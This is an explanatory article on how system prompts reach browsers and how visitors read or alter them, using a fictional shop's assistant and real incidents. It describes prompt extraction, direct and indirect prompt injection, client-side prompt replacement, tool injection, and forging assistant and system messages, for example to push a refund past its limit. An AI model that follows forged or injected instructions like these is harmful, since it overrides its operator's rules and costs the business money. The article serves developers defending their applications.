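# System prompts in browser code: how they are read, how attackers use them, and what secrecy can protect

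## What is a system prompt, and how does it end up in a browser?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a user's messages to a language model to set the model's role, its rules and the tools it can use. It lets the developer turn a general model into a maths tutor or a bank's help desk without retraining it. Users do not normally see these instructions on the screen, but in some web applications the text is on their computers, inside the page's JavaScript code.

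System prompts often mix matters of tone with business rules. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, a guidance page from a non-profit foundation for software security, gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An invented online shop, Fernhill Outdoor, can stand for the many businesses with a similar assistant. Its whole system prompt is this:

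```
You are the customer assistant of Fernhill Outdoor, an online shop
for camping equipment. Answer questions about products, deliveries
and returns. Be brief and polite.
You may approve refunds of up to $200 without review. Pass larger
requests to a member of staff.
Never discuss the orders of other customers.
To pay a refund, call the tool issue_refund(order_id, amount).
```

Along with the prompt, the application gives the model a tool definition for `issue_refund`. The definition contains the function's name, a description and its parameters, which here are an order number and an amount of money. The function itself is ordinary code in the shop's software. The model cannot run it and can only output a request for the application to run it.

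### How an application builds one input

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which tokens come next. Training it for conversation does not change this. Hugging Face maintains a widely used library for running open models, and its guide *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

The application keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The usual roles are system, user, assistant (the model's earlier replies) and tool (function results). Software called a chat template then joins the messages into one string, adding special markers that show where each message starts and which role it has. These markers differ between models. Hugging Face shows two models that use quite different markers even though they were built on the same base model.

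OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, documents the full prompt layout for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). A system message comes first and gives the model's identity and the date. A developer message follows with the application's instructions and tool definitions, and then comes the user's message. Somewhat confusingly, the developer message is what most people call the system prompt.

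When a Fernhill customer asks for $40 back on a broken lamp, the application sends the sequence so far to the model. The model outputs the function name `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount, then stops generating. The application runs the function, adds the result to the end of the sequence as a tool message, and sends the entire sequence again so that the model can write a reply to the customer. Because the system prompt is part of that sequence, the application sends it with every request.

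According to OpenAI (2024), the application always sets a message's role label, and the model never generates it. A sentence counts as part of the system message because the program that composed the request put it there. If that program runs in a visitor's browser, the visitor also controls the labels.

### Why the system message wins only some of the time

Nothing in the token sequence makes a model follow the system message over the user's, so model developers have to train it to do so. When OpenAI researchers first proposed such training, they argued that models often gave developers' prompts the same priority as text from strangers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'instruction hierarchy' could make AI models harder to fool*. The ranking they proposed is called the instruction hierarchy.

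OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes one way to teach a model to put higher-ranking messages first. Each training task pairs a simple rule in a higher-ranking message, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", with a lower-ranking message designed to make the model break it. A short script checks the answer, and the model gets a reward if it followed the rule. This training raised the score of GPT-5 Mini, a small model, from 0.83 to 0.95 on an internal test of conflicts between developer and user. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models also learn to defer to the system prompt from ordinary chat data, because the assistant in recorded conversations nearly always follows it.

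The strength of the preference depends heavily on the model. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in a structured data format or in plain prose. They put one instruction from each pair in the system message and the other in the user's message. The eight models they tested followed the system instruction between 10% and 96% of the time. Every model followed the same instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them, so difficulty does not explain the spread. One of the eight, Gemma-3-27B, has a chat template with no separate system role, so the template pastes the system text into the user's turn.

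Large commercial models do better, though unevenly. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark*. On average, the models followed system instructions over users' conflicting requests in 84.6% of cases, and GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3%. Two of the test categories resemble Fernhill's rules. Models kept to limits on a tool call's arguments, such as Fernhill's $200 ceiling, in 91.5% of cases, and to limits on disclosing information in 82.0%. The tests used direct or roundabout requests built from templates, which are easier to resist than an attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

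It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the system role itself. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) presented identical text to 14 open-weight models in different ways. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, a policy at the start of the conversation took precedence less often in the real system or developer message than in a user message with a line naming it as the operator's policy. The gap was about 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model they tested.

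Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained a classifier on models' internal states, using the same passages inside different role markers so the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. Then they put an entire conversation inside user markers. The classifier still gave passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and 2% of being user text. At least in gpt-oss-20b, the model they examined here, a passage's style outweighed its role marker.

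### Terms for the attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or its instructions forbid. Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as instructions. The two overlap. A Fernhill customer who gets a $500 refund by typing a false notice from the management has used both.

That case is direct prompt injection, because the user typed the text. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a page, file or message that the model processes. Someone might hide a command in an order's delivery notes, and the assistant would read it when a tool returned the order's details. Filtering out instructions is hard because whether a message is an instruction or data depends on its context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is harmless content in one conversation but, with identical wording, is a directive to share confidential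 details in another.

Prompt extraction means recovering a system prompt, exactly or in substance, by querying the model and studying its answers. OWASP points out that people who use an application and watch how it responds can work out many of its rules without seeing the wording. Copying a prompt from a website's code is different because it doesn't require querying the model.

### Four places to put the prompt

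Most applications send their messages over the internet to a model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, instead of running a model themselves, and they pay for what they use. A provider key, usually called an API key, identifies the account that pays. Anthropic compares it to a credit card number because anyone who obtains the key can run up charges on the owner's account.

Client-side code runs on a device the visitor controls, unlike server-side code, which runs on the developer's machines. A build tool merges and compresses the client-side code into a set of JavaScript files called a bundle, which the website sends to each visitor's browser. If a developer writes a system prompt into client-side code, the prompt goes into the bundle, where a visitor can find it with the browser's own tools.

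| Arrangement | Who holds the prompt | Who holds the provider key |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call: the browser contacts the provider itself | The visitor's browser | The visitor's browser |
| Relay: the browser composes the prompt and the developer's server forwards it | The visitor's browser | The developer's server |
| Server-composed prompt: the browser sends only the user's side of the chat | The developer's server | The developer's server |
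| On-device model: the model runs on the visitor's machine | The visitor's device | Nobody, as there is no provider to pay |

In a direct call, the page's own JavaScript builds the request and sends it to the model provider. In OpenAI's JavaScript library, the system prompt is a plain string called `instructions`, a line away from the user's input. Some applications make direct calls with keys that visitors supply. *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a German-learning application of this kind, which has no server and stores each user's key on that user's device. The developer doesn't have to pay for visitors' usage, but the prompt is still unprotected because it has to be included in the application that everyone downloads.

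A relay is a program on the developer's server that adds the key to each request and passes it to the provider. In the simplest version, the browser still assembles the full list of messages, including the system prompt, and the relay forwards whatever it receives. A visitor can then change the prompt as well as read it. In *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) observe that a provider receives only the finished prompt, never the user's original query, and so cannot tell whether anyone tampered with it in between. They were considering dishonest application developers, but the provider also cannot detect tampering that happens in a browser.

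With a server-composed prompt, the browser sends only what the customer typed. The server inserts those words into a gap in the service's prompt and gives the combined text to the model, the basic pattern described by Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*. Fernhill's $200 rule would then not appear in the bundle, although a visitor could still attempt prompt extraction through the chat window.

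When a model runs on the visitor's device, the weights, chat template and prompt must all be on that device, because the software assembles the input there. OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss format notes that a provider's software normally handles the formatting, but anyone who builds their own system for running the model must produce the token sequence themselves. The owner can inspect that sequence like any other data on the device.

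### Why prototypes tend to start with a direct call

Calling the API directly from the browser takes the least work. A developer needs only a web page, an API key and a few lines of code, and can put the page on free hosting that only serves static files. In *Private and public API Key to build browser client apps*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wanted chatbots to run entirely in the browser to avoid "the costs and latency of a server backend". That is reasonable for a demonstration that only its maker will open.

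Providers discourage developers from calling their models directly from a browser, but they allow it. OpenAI's library won't run in a browser unless the developer turns on a setting named `dangerouslyAllowBrowser`, and the blog post *dangerous #013* mentions a similar switch at Anthropic. OpenAI's documentation accepts temporary use for development and use inside an organisation whose members are trusted. Smaller tools do the same. For example, the smart-components library's manual, *OpenAI adapter*, offers a direct connection for demonstrations only and warns that any key a developer gives it will end up in the bundle. That includes a key in an environment variable, a setting stored outside the source code that developers often assume is safe, because the build tool copies its value into the bundle.

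In *Any safe way to have a client-side app talk to OpenAI API*, a developer with a working application realises, while planning the launch, that any user could find the API key by watching the network traffic. A reply in the thread *Web implentation and keeping the API key private?* describes the usual solution, a relay, in which the key stays on the server and the browser talks only to that server. These are individual accounts and don't show how many developers use a relay, but OpenAI's official advice is the same. Its *Best practices for API key safety* tells developers never to put a key in a browser or mobile application and to route requests through their own server.

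All of this advice is about the key, because a stolen key costs money immediately. A developer can follow it fully by moving the key to a relay and still leave the system prompt in the bundle.

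## How can anyone read a prompt that a website has sent to the browser?

A browser has to download a page's JavaScript before running it, and desktop browsers include developer tools that show visitors the downloaded code. Programmers use these tools to debug their own pages, but the tools also work on other people's. A visitor can therefore read a system prompt in a bundle without breaking into anything, often with just a text search.

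### Searching the downloaded code

Suppose Fernhill's developer has moved the provider key to a relay but left the prompt in the browser code. Part of the source file looks like this:

```js
// Refund limit agreed with finance. Review before Christmas.
const systemPrompt = `You are the customer assistant of Fernhill Outdoor, an online shop
for camping equipment. Answer questions about products, deliveries
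and returns. Be brief and polite.
You may approve refunds of up to $200 without review. Pass larger
requests to a member of staff.
Never discuss the orders of other customers.
To pay a refund, call the tool issue_refund(order_id, amount).`;

async function askAssistant(conversation) {
  const messages = [{ role: "system", content: systemPrompt }, ...conversation];
  const response = await fetch("/api/chat", {
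    method: "POST",
    body: JSON.stringify({ messages }),
  });
  return response.json();
}
```

The `fetch` call near the end sends the messages to the relay. Before the site goes live, a build tool minifies the code, which means that it removes comments and unnecessary spaces and shortens names so that the file downloads faster. Afterwards the same code looks roughly like this:

```js
const t=`You are the customer assistant of Fernhill Outdoor, an online shop
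for camping equipment. Answer questions about products, deliveries
and returns. Be brief and polite.
You may approve refunds of up to $200 without review. Pass larger
requests to a member of staff.
Never discuss the orders of other customers.
To pay a refund, call the tool issue_refund(order_id, amount).`;async function n(e){const s=[{role:"system",content:t},...e];return(await fetch("/api/chat",{method:"POST",body:JSON.stringify({messages:s})})).json()}
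```

The build tool has removed the comment about the finance department and renamed `systemPrompt` to `t` and `askAssistant` to `n`, but it has left every character of the prompt unchanged. Variable names matter only inside the program, so the tool can replace them throughout without changing how the program behaves. Changing the prompt would change the instructions that the program sends to the model. The field names `messages`, `role` and `content` also survive, because the relay requires them. If the bundle includes the tool definition, the name `issue_refund` will be there too, since the model has to output that exact name for the application to recognise it.

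Emelianova's *Search*, a page of Chrome's documentation, describes a panel that searches every file a web page has loaded. The panel accepts exact words or regular expressions (patterns that can match many different strings), and clicking a result opens the file at that line. A visitor who has never seen Fernhill's prompt could search for `role:"system"`, or for "You are", which is how many prompts begin. The panel lists every match in a line separately, so it also works well on minified code, which often consists of a few enormous lines.

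An even simpler command, View Page Source, displays the HTML document that the server sent. It leaves out separate JavaScript files, so it would not show Fernhill's prompt, but it does show any prompts written into the HTML itself.

### Code that arrives later

A search only covers what the browser has loaded so far. Large sites often split their bundle into pieces and load some only when a visitor needs them. Fernhill's page might download the assistant's code only when a customer clicks the chat button, so a search before the click would find nothing. The visitor can open the chat and search again, or request the missing file directly, because the code already on the page must contain what is needed to work out its address.

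This matters most for features meant for a few people. Fernhill might give its staff an assistant with a higher refund limit and hide the button that opens it from customers, but leave the file containing its prompt on the same public server. Unless the server checks who is requesting the file, a customer can download it and read the prompt.

A prompt can also reach the browser as data, for instance in a separate file that the page's code fetches when the chat opens. Willison (2020) noted in *Search across all loaded resources in Firefox* that Firefox's debugger search left out such data. The Network pane's search covered it, but only if the user started the search before the page requested the data. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a site sends no prompt.

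### What a source map adds

Minified code is difficult to debug, even for the person who wrote it. Build tools can therefore produce a source map, a file that links the compressed code back to the original. Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2026) sets out the standard format, which is a structured text file. A map for Fernhill's assistant would look something like this, with the long fields cut short:

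```json
{
  "version": 3,
  "sources": ["src/assistant.js"],
  "names": ["systemPrompt", "askAssistant", "conversation"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// Refund limit agreed with finance. Review before..."],
  "mappings": "..."
}
```

The `mappings` field connects positions in the compressed file with positions in the original. The `sourcesContent` field matters most to an outside reader. Documentation in the code repository of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes it as an optional list of the contents of the original source files. When a developer includes this field, anyone with the map can read the original text without reconstructing it.

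A bundle usually ends with a comment containing the map's address, which the browser's developer tools can use to download the map and display the original files. If the comment is deleted but the map is still on the server, a visitor may find the map by adding `.map` to the bundle's address.

Someone who only wants Fernhill's prompt doesn't need the map, because the prompt is legible in the minified file. The map restores what minification removed, such as the note that the refund limit came from the finance department and is due for review before Christmas. It also makes the surrounding code much easier to follow. A developer who keeps the map off the public server protects those details but leaves the prompt exposed.

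### Reading the request as it leaves

A visitor can find the prompt without reading the code by looking at what the page sends. The network panel in a browser's developer tools lists each request and its contents. When a Fernhill customer asks about a broken lamp, the request to `/api/chat` contains the list of messages, the first of which is the system prompt. According to Emelianova, the search bar in Chrome's network panel covers the headers, payloads and responses of these requests, so the visitor doesn't have to check them one at a time.

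Web encryption stops other people from reading the request as it travels between the browser and the server. The visitor can still read it because they are viewing it inside the browser, at one end of the encrypted connection.

The request can be more informative than the bundle because it contains the finished text that the relay will receive. A program may assemble its prompt from dozens of fragments, adding the date, the customer's name or the contents of the shopping basket. Someone reading the bundle would have to work out how the fragments fit together.

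A breakpoint is useful when the request itself is hard to read. Programmers use breakpoints to pause a program at a chosen point and see what their code is doing. Microsoft's documentation for the Edge browser describes a type that triggers on outgoing requests. The user enters all or part of a web address, and the browser pauses on the line of code that makes a matching request. Mozilla's *Set an XHR breakpoint* describes the Firefox equivalent. During the pause, the user can examine the program's current state, and the debugger displays the call stack, the chain of functions that led to the request.

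On Fernhill's site, a visitor could set a breakpoint on requests to any address containing `/api/chat` and then ask the assistant a question. The browser would pause at the `fetch` call inside the function `n`, and the debugger would show the current value of each variable. The variable `t` would hold the entire prompt, so the visitor could read it without understanding the surrounding code.

If the model runs on the visitor's device, there is no outgoing request to catch. But the page still has to pass the prompt to the software that runs the model, and the visitor can pause the page's code at that point and read the prompt.

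### Why encoding the prompt doesn't hide it

A developer who finds the prompt in the bundle may decide to disguise it. The simplest method is to store it in an encoding such as Base64, which represents any data using a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. The opening of Fernhill's prompt would become:

```js
const t=atob("WW91IGFyZSB0aGUgY3VzdG9tZXIgYXNzaXN0YW50...");
```

Encoding the prompt in Base64 hides it from a casual search for "You are the customer assistant" and from programs that collect prompts by looking for familiar phrases. But anyone who recognises `atob` in the code as the browser's standard function for decoding Base64 can decode the string in the browser's console in seconds.

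Real encryption makes the stored prompt look better protected, but a visitor can still read it. The page has to decrypt the prompt before sending it, so the visitor's browser must have the key and the code that uses it, whether the key is in the bundle or arrives from the server just before use. The visitor doesn't have to find the key, because the decrypted prompt appears in the request.

The developer could also have the page encrypt the request and the relay decrypt it. The network panel would then show unreadable text, but a breakpoint could still expose the prompt, because the page must hold it in readable form before encrypting it. The call stack shows which function passed the text to the encryption code, so the visitor can pause there on the next attempt.

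| What the developer does | Text search of the bundle | Request body | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minifies the code | Finds the prompt | Shows the prompt | Shows the prompt |
| Encodes or encrypts the prompt in the bundle | Finds nothing readable | Shows the prompt | Shows the prompt |
| Also encrypts the request in the page's code | Finds nothing readable | Shows encrypted text | Shows the prompt |
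| Composes the prompt on the server | Finds nothing | Shows only the customer's words | Shows only the customer's words |

Encryption can hide a prompt that passes through the browser if the browser never has to decrypt it. The server could encrypt the prompt with a key that only it holds, send the result to the page, and decrypt it when the page sends it back. This only works because the server then composes the request to the model, so it is usually simpler to keep the prompt on the server. Users may still be able to extract the prompt by questioning the model, but they cannot read it in the browser.

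### Variables that a build tool copies into public code

An environment variable can put a prompt into the bundle, just as it can a provider key. Web projects often keep these variables in a file named `.env`, which the usual setup leaves out of the project's code repository.

Whether the build tool publishes a variable depends on a prefix. The documentation of Next.js, a framework for building web applications, explains that environment variables are available only on the server by default. If a variable's name begins with `NEXT_PUBLIC_`, the build tool replaces each reference to it with its actual value in the JavaScript that goes to the browser. Vite's *Env Variables and Modes* describes the same arrangement for another popular build tool, with the prefix `VITE_`. Fernhill's developer might put this line in `.env`:

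```txt
VITE_SYSTEM_PROMPT="You are the customer assistant of Fernhill Outdoor..."
```

The source code would then contain only the reference `import.meta.env.VITE_SYSTEM_PROMPT`, so anyone reviewing it would not see the prompt itself. After the build, the bundle would contain the prompt's full text, just as if the developer had typed it into the code.

The prefix is meant to make publication a deliberate choice, but developers can easily add it just to fix an error. Suppose a developer first names the variable `SYSTEM_PROMPT`. Browser code that reads it gets `undefined`, and the assistant stops working. Adding the prefix fixes the error but also publishes the prompt. Vite's documentation warns against putting sensitive information in variables with the prefix.

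Next.js also lets developers include values in browser code without a prefix, by listing them under `env` in the project's configuration file, `next.config.js`. According to the Next.js documentation, the build will always include these values in the JavaScript bundle. A check that looks only for names beginning with `NEXT_PUBLIC_` would miss them.

The build tool copies the value into the files it produces, so changing the setting later doesn't change those files. If Fernhill removes a sentence from the prompt in `.env`, the public bundle keeps the old sentence until the developer builds and publishes the site again. Even then, anyone who saved the earlier bundle can still read the sentence.

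### Grok's personas in the page source

In August 2025, the website of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed the prompts behind its AI personas. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* first reported the exposure, and the OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas*, an entry in an AI incident database, dates the first articles to 18 August. The personas included a romantic anime character, a doctor, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist" whose prompt told the model to hold wild theories about everything.

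A Mashable article, reposted as iwirednews' *Grok cant decide if its therapist companion is a therapist or not* (2025), explained that visitors could read the prompts by right-clicking on the site and choosing View Page Source. Its only technical advice was to turn on line wrapping so that the whole document wouldn't appear as one unmanageable line. The prompts were still there when the article came out.

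The article reported a conflict between what the site told users and what it told the model. The site showed users a disclaimer that Grok was not a therapist and advised them to seek professional help. The hidden prompt stated that the model was not licensed but instructed it to behave "exactly like a real, compassionate therapist" and to use techniques from established therapies. It also told the model to provide immediate resources and encourage professional help if a user mentioned self-harm. Users could not have compared the disclaimer with these instructions if the prompt had stayed on the server.

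How xAI's software used these prompts is less clear. View Page Source displays the document the server sent, so the prompts were in that document, but the reports do not establish that they were in a JavaScript bundle. The reports also do not show whether the browser added a persona's prompt to each request. The server may have kept its own copy and included the text in the page by mistake, in which case visitors could read the prompts but not change the copy the server used.

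### Open WebUI's response to ordinary users

Keeping a prompt on a server does not protect it if the server then sends it to users. Open WebUI is an open-source chat application that an organisation can run on its own machines. An administrator can set up models for other people, each with its own system prompt. OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-2741* (13 July 2026) reports that ordinary users could read those prompts.

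When a user logged in, the page automatically requested a list of available models from `/api/models`. The response included the system prompt that the administrator had written for each one. The user could read these prompts by opening the browser's network panel and looking at the response, without asking the model anything or changing the request.

A chat page needs the models' names so that a user can choose between them, but it does not need their prompts. The advisory recommends sending ordinary users only the name and other non-sensitive details. Sending the prompts too is an easy mistake to make when a server stores each model's settings in one record, because sending the whole record takes less work than picking out the fields the page needs. The page can look normal because the extra text never appears on the screen.

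The advisory describes the fault in version 0.6.40, lists all versions before 0.8.9 as affected, and rates its severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. The attacker needed an account, but one login was enough to get the prompts of every model available to that user. A developer who has moved a prompt to the server should therefore check the server's responses as well as the bundle.

### Claude Code's source map

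Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs on the user's computer, not in a browser, but Anthropic has distributed it as JavaScript through npm, a public registry of software packages. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found on 31 March 2026 that version 2.1.88 included a source map.

Trend Micro, a security company, traced the exposure to two settings. Bun, the build tool, generates full source maps by default, and Anthropic's `.npmignore` file, which lists what npm should leave out of a package, did not exclude files ending in `.map`. The package therefore included the 59.8-megabyte file `cli.js.map`. According to Trend Micro, that file's `sourcesContent` field held the original source code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, and the corresponding build files were in a publicly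 accessible storage bucket.

Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) lists system prompts among the exposed material. In a statement reproduced by The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. The company withdrew the version, but InfoQ reports that people had copied the code to several public repositories within hours.

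People probably did not need the source map to read the prompts. If the program on the user's computer composes them, the compressed file `cli.js` has to contain their text, as Fernhill's bundle does. The file is still JavaScript, and a formatting tool can restore its line breaks, so reading it is easier than the common term "decompiling" suggests. The map disclosed far more than the prompts, because it gave readers the rest of the program with its original names and structure.

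Withdrawing a source map also does not stop a later release from including one. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports that Anthropic fixed a similar exposure in Claude Code in 2025, but the problem returned in version 2.1.88. When a build tool creates source maps by default, every release needs a rule to keep them out of the package.

### Earlier finds in Copilot and macOS

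People were reading prompt code on their own computers before these incidents. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and its early version ran as an extension to the editor VS Code. The programmer Thakkar wanted to know how Copilot suggested functions from other files in a project, so he took apart its main file, `extension.js`. He separated the compressed file into modules, wrote programs to make each one easier to read, and named and annotated the most interesting parts by hand. Rickard (2022), in *ML Developer Experience*, mentioned coming across a reverse engineering of Copilot in December of that year, which fits the date of Thakkar's work.

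Thakkar recovered the method Copilot used to choose the contents of its prompt, which were mostly the user's own code. He did not find a hidden set of instructions like Fernhill's. The extension took the text before and after the cursor and added the file's path. It then divided other relevant files into overlapping windows of 60 lines and compared each window with the current file by the proportion of words they shared. The most similar window from each file went into the prompt. If the client chooses the material for a prompt, the rules for choosing are public, even if the server keeps the prompt template secret.

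Besides the prompt code, Thakkar found a small statistical model and its numerical weights in the file. The extension used this model to decide whether to contact the language model, based on 11 features such as whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the extension sent no request. Thakkar also changed one function to switch on detailed logging, and the language model's name appeared in the logs as "cushman-ml". From this he inferred that Copilot was using a model with 12 billion parameters rather than 175 billion.

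Microsoft later made some of this effort unnecessary. Willison reports in *microsoft/vscode-copilot-chat* that the company released the code of Copilot's chat extension under an open-source licence in 2025, so he could look for the prompts in the published files.

The 2024 macOS case required even less work. A Reddit user running a test version of macOS 15.1 found what appeared to be the prompts for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, in an ordinary system folder. Tsai notes in *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts* that the files were on Macs whose owners had joined the Apple Intelligence test. Willison (2024) reproduces one prompt, for rewriting email replies, in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*. It begins with a placeholder for the marker that opens a system message and then gives the instructions in plain English.

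Anyone with such a Mac could open the files without developer tools. The prompts attracted attention partly because they included an instruction not to hallucinate, or make things up. heise online's *AI* reported that some experts questioned whether a model could reliably follow such an instruction. Apple could have encrypted the files, but software on the Mac would still have had to decrypt them before a model there could use the prompts.

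### How common is it?

In these cases, both large companies and small projects sent prompts to users' devices. The number of websites that do this is unknown, and these cases can't be used to estimate it because reporters and researchers looked at these products for being famous or widely used. Only the Grok case involved prompts that a public website sent to its visitors.

JavaScript Obfuscator's *Your AI system prompt is in your bundle* describes prototypes that go into production with their prompts, tool definitions and sometimes keys still in the page. The account is plausible, but it includes no count of affected sites, and the company has an interest in presenting the problem as widespread because it sells protection for browser code.

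To reliably count the websites that send system prompts to the browser, researchers would need to open the chat features, record the requests and responses, and check that the text they found was the prompt the application actually used. Searching the front pages of many websites for `role:"system"` would miss prompts in code that loads after a click or a login, encoded prompts, and prompts that arrive as data. It would also pick up false matches, such as examples in programming tutorials or library code.

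## What if the browser can also change what the model is told?

Reading Fernhill's prompt doesn't change how the assistant behaves. But if the browser also supplies the prompt, a visitor can rewrite it, and the model then follows the visitor's rules instead of the shop's. How much a visitor can rewrite depends on what the server accepts from the browser.

### Replacing the prompt

In its simplest form, Fernhill's relay looks like this:

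```js
app.post("/api/chat", async (req, res) => {
  const answer = await callModel({ messages: req.body.messages });
  res.json(answer);
});
```

The function `callModel` adds the provider key. A visitor can copy a request from the browser's network panel, edit the system message and send the result from any program. They could delete the sentence about the $200 limit or replace the whole prompt. The relay has no copy of the original prompt to check against, so it forwards the edited version.

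This doesn't require a jailbreak, because the visitor has written the system message. A model that follows system messages more reliably will also follow the replacement more reliably. The model's trained refusals, such as declining to help someone build a weapon, remain because they don't come from Fernhill's prompt.

One likely use of the flaw is to run a general-purpose model at the shop's expense. Criminals have already hijacked cloud-based models and resold access to them, as Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) note in *When AI Meets the Web*. Refunds are a more direct risk. Without the $200 rule, the model may well request a $500 refund, and Fernhill will pay it unless the shop's software separately checks the amount.

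Some applications also let the browser supply tool definitions, so an attacker can add a malicious tool. Microsoft calls this client-side tool injection in its security guidance for AG-UI, a protocol that connects user interfaces to AI agents. In its example, a tool's description instructs the model to include every available user ID in each call. Microsoft tells developers not to let browsers contact an AG-UI server directly.

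Developers sometimes create this flaw deliberately. Merit Systems' guide *Passing System Prompts from Client to Server* shows how to put a prompt in the browser's request and have the server give it to the model. This is reasonable when users are meant to write their own instructions, but in a shopping assistant it lets customers change the shop's rules.

### When the provider key is in the page too

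If the page calls the provider directly, a visitor can take the API key and ignore the application. They can send any messages to any model the key allows, and the developer pays. The developer has to revoke the key to stop them, because rewriting the prompt or closing the website leaves the key working.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites for exposed credentials, using records from September 2025. They tested each candidate with a harmless request to the service that had issued it, and found 181 working OpenAI keys on 256 sites. The real number is probably higher, because they did not search other pages and their software could miss keys that a page assembles from fragments.

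Across the 14 services checked, 62% of the exposures in JavaScript files were in bundles. A developer who scans only the source code could miss these, since the build tool may insert the key later. The credentials stayed public for an average of 12 months, although OpenAI keys tended to disappear sooner.

After Demir and colleagues notified the owners, the number of OpenAI exposures fell from 153 to 44 within two weeks. But many owners removed the key from the page without revoking it. Such a key still works for anyone who copied it earlier or finds it in an archived version of the page.

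A chatbot can expose its owner's API key even if the owner never writes any code. Kaya and colleagues found a chatbot plugin that contacted OpenAI from the visitor's browser and revealed the site owner's key in plain text. The plugin was active on more than 130 sites in August 2024. Its developer only partly fixed the problem, even after a second notice.

Keys that were once safe to publish can also become dangerous. According to ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* (2026), the company Truffle Security found 2,863 Google keys in public website code that gave access to Gemini, Google's family of models. Google had intended the keys only to identify projects for billing, but they gained access to Gemini when someone enabled its API in the same project. Google gave no explicit warning of this. An attacker with such a key could read uploaded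 files and run up charges. United Nations University advises owners to check their oldest keys first, because developers are most likely to have published those under the earlier guidance that the keys weren't secret.

### Forging the conversation

Suppose Fernhill moves both the key and the prompt to its server, but the browser still keeps the record of the conversation. The server now builds the list of messages like this:

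```js
const messages = [
  { role: "system", content: systemPrompt },
  ...req.body.history,
];
```

A visitor can no longer delete the system prompt, but each request to the model also includes the earlier conversation, which here comes from the browser. Altering that conversation is called history forging.

Suppose a customer asks for a $500 refund on a tent, and the assistant replies that staff must review it first. When the customer writes again, the browser prepares a request containing their first message, the assistant's reply and the new message, which asks the assistant to go ahead. Before the browser sends the request, the customer replaces the assistant's reply with an invented one confirming that a manager has approved the refund. They also add a message, labelled as a system message, that raises the refund limit for this order.

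The server puts Fernhill's genuine prompt at the top and sends everything to the model. The model receives the $200 rule, a later system message that contradicts it, and a reply in which the model itself appears to agree. It can't check who wrote each message. If it follows the forged ones, it outputs a request to run `issue_refund` for $500.

A customer could also forge a tool message, such as a report that the order had passed a fraud check. Microsoft tells developers using its Agent Framework to treat assistant and tool messages as untrusted, like user messages, and never to put untrusted input in system messages.

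### Seventeen chatbot plugins

Kaya and colleagues studied history forging in chatbot plugins, which website owners install instead of writing their own chatbot. They searched the plugin marketplace of WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and got 116 results. They kept seven after excluding plugins that were rarely installed, did not run a chatbot based on a language model or could not be tested locally. They found ten more, which work on any website, through search engines and blog posts comparing products.

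The researchers looked for sites using these 17 plugins by searching for distinctive markers in the HTML of pages saved by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 10,417 websites in an August 2024 snapshot and 17,474 in one from April 2025. When they visited 200 of the sites at random, only 125 had a chatbot that answered.

They then installed each plugin on their own test site and inspected its network traffic. Three plugins used WebSocket, which keeps a connection open so that the server can keep track of the conversation. The other 14 sent each message in a separate HTTP POST request, the ordinary way for a page to submit data. Eight of these 14 had the browser send the conversation history with each request and didn't check whether anyone had changed it. About 8,000 of the sites used one of these eight plugins.

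All eight plugins accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. Site administrators would have struggled to notice, because none of the plugins' dashboards showed any sign of the forgery. The dashboards displayed the chatbot's original greeting even if the attacker had replaced it, and left out system messages. With three of the plugins, however, the site owner could use their account to see the forged messages in the model provider's logs.

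### How much does forging help an attacker?

Kaya and colleagues first used forged messages to try to extract chatbots' system prompts on 300 randomly chosen websites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt without forging anything worked on 1% of the sites. Adding a forged system message worked on 56%, and adding a forged assistant message worked on 55%. Together, the two kinds of forged message extracted prompts from 219 chatbots, or 73%.

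These figures exaggerate the effect of forging itself, because the forged message also contained instructions designed to persuade the model, while the simple request only asked a question. The researchers also couldn't compare the answers with the real prompts, so they judged success by whether an answer read like a system prompt. Most of the answers were probably genuine, since 76% closely matched a published template.

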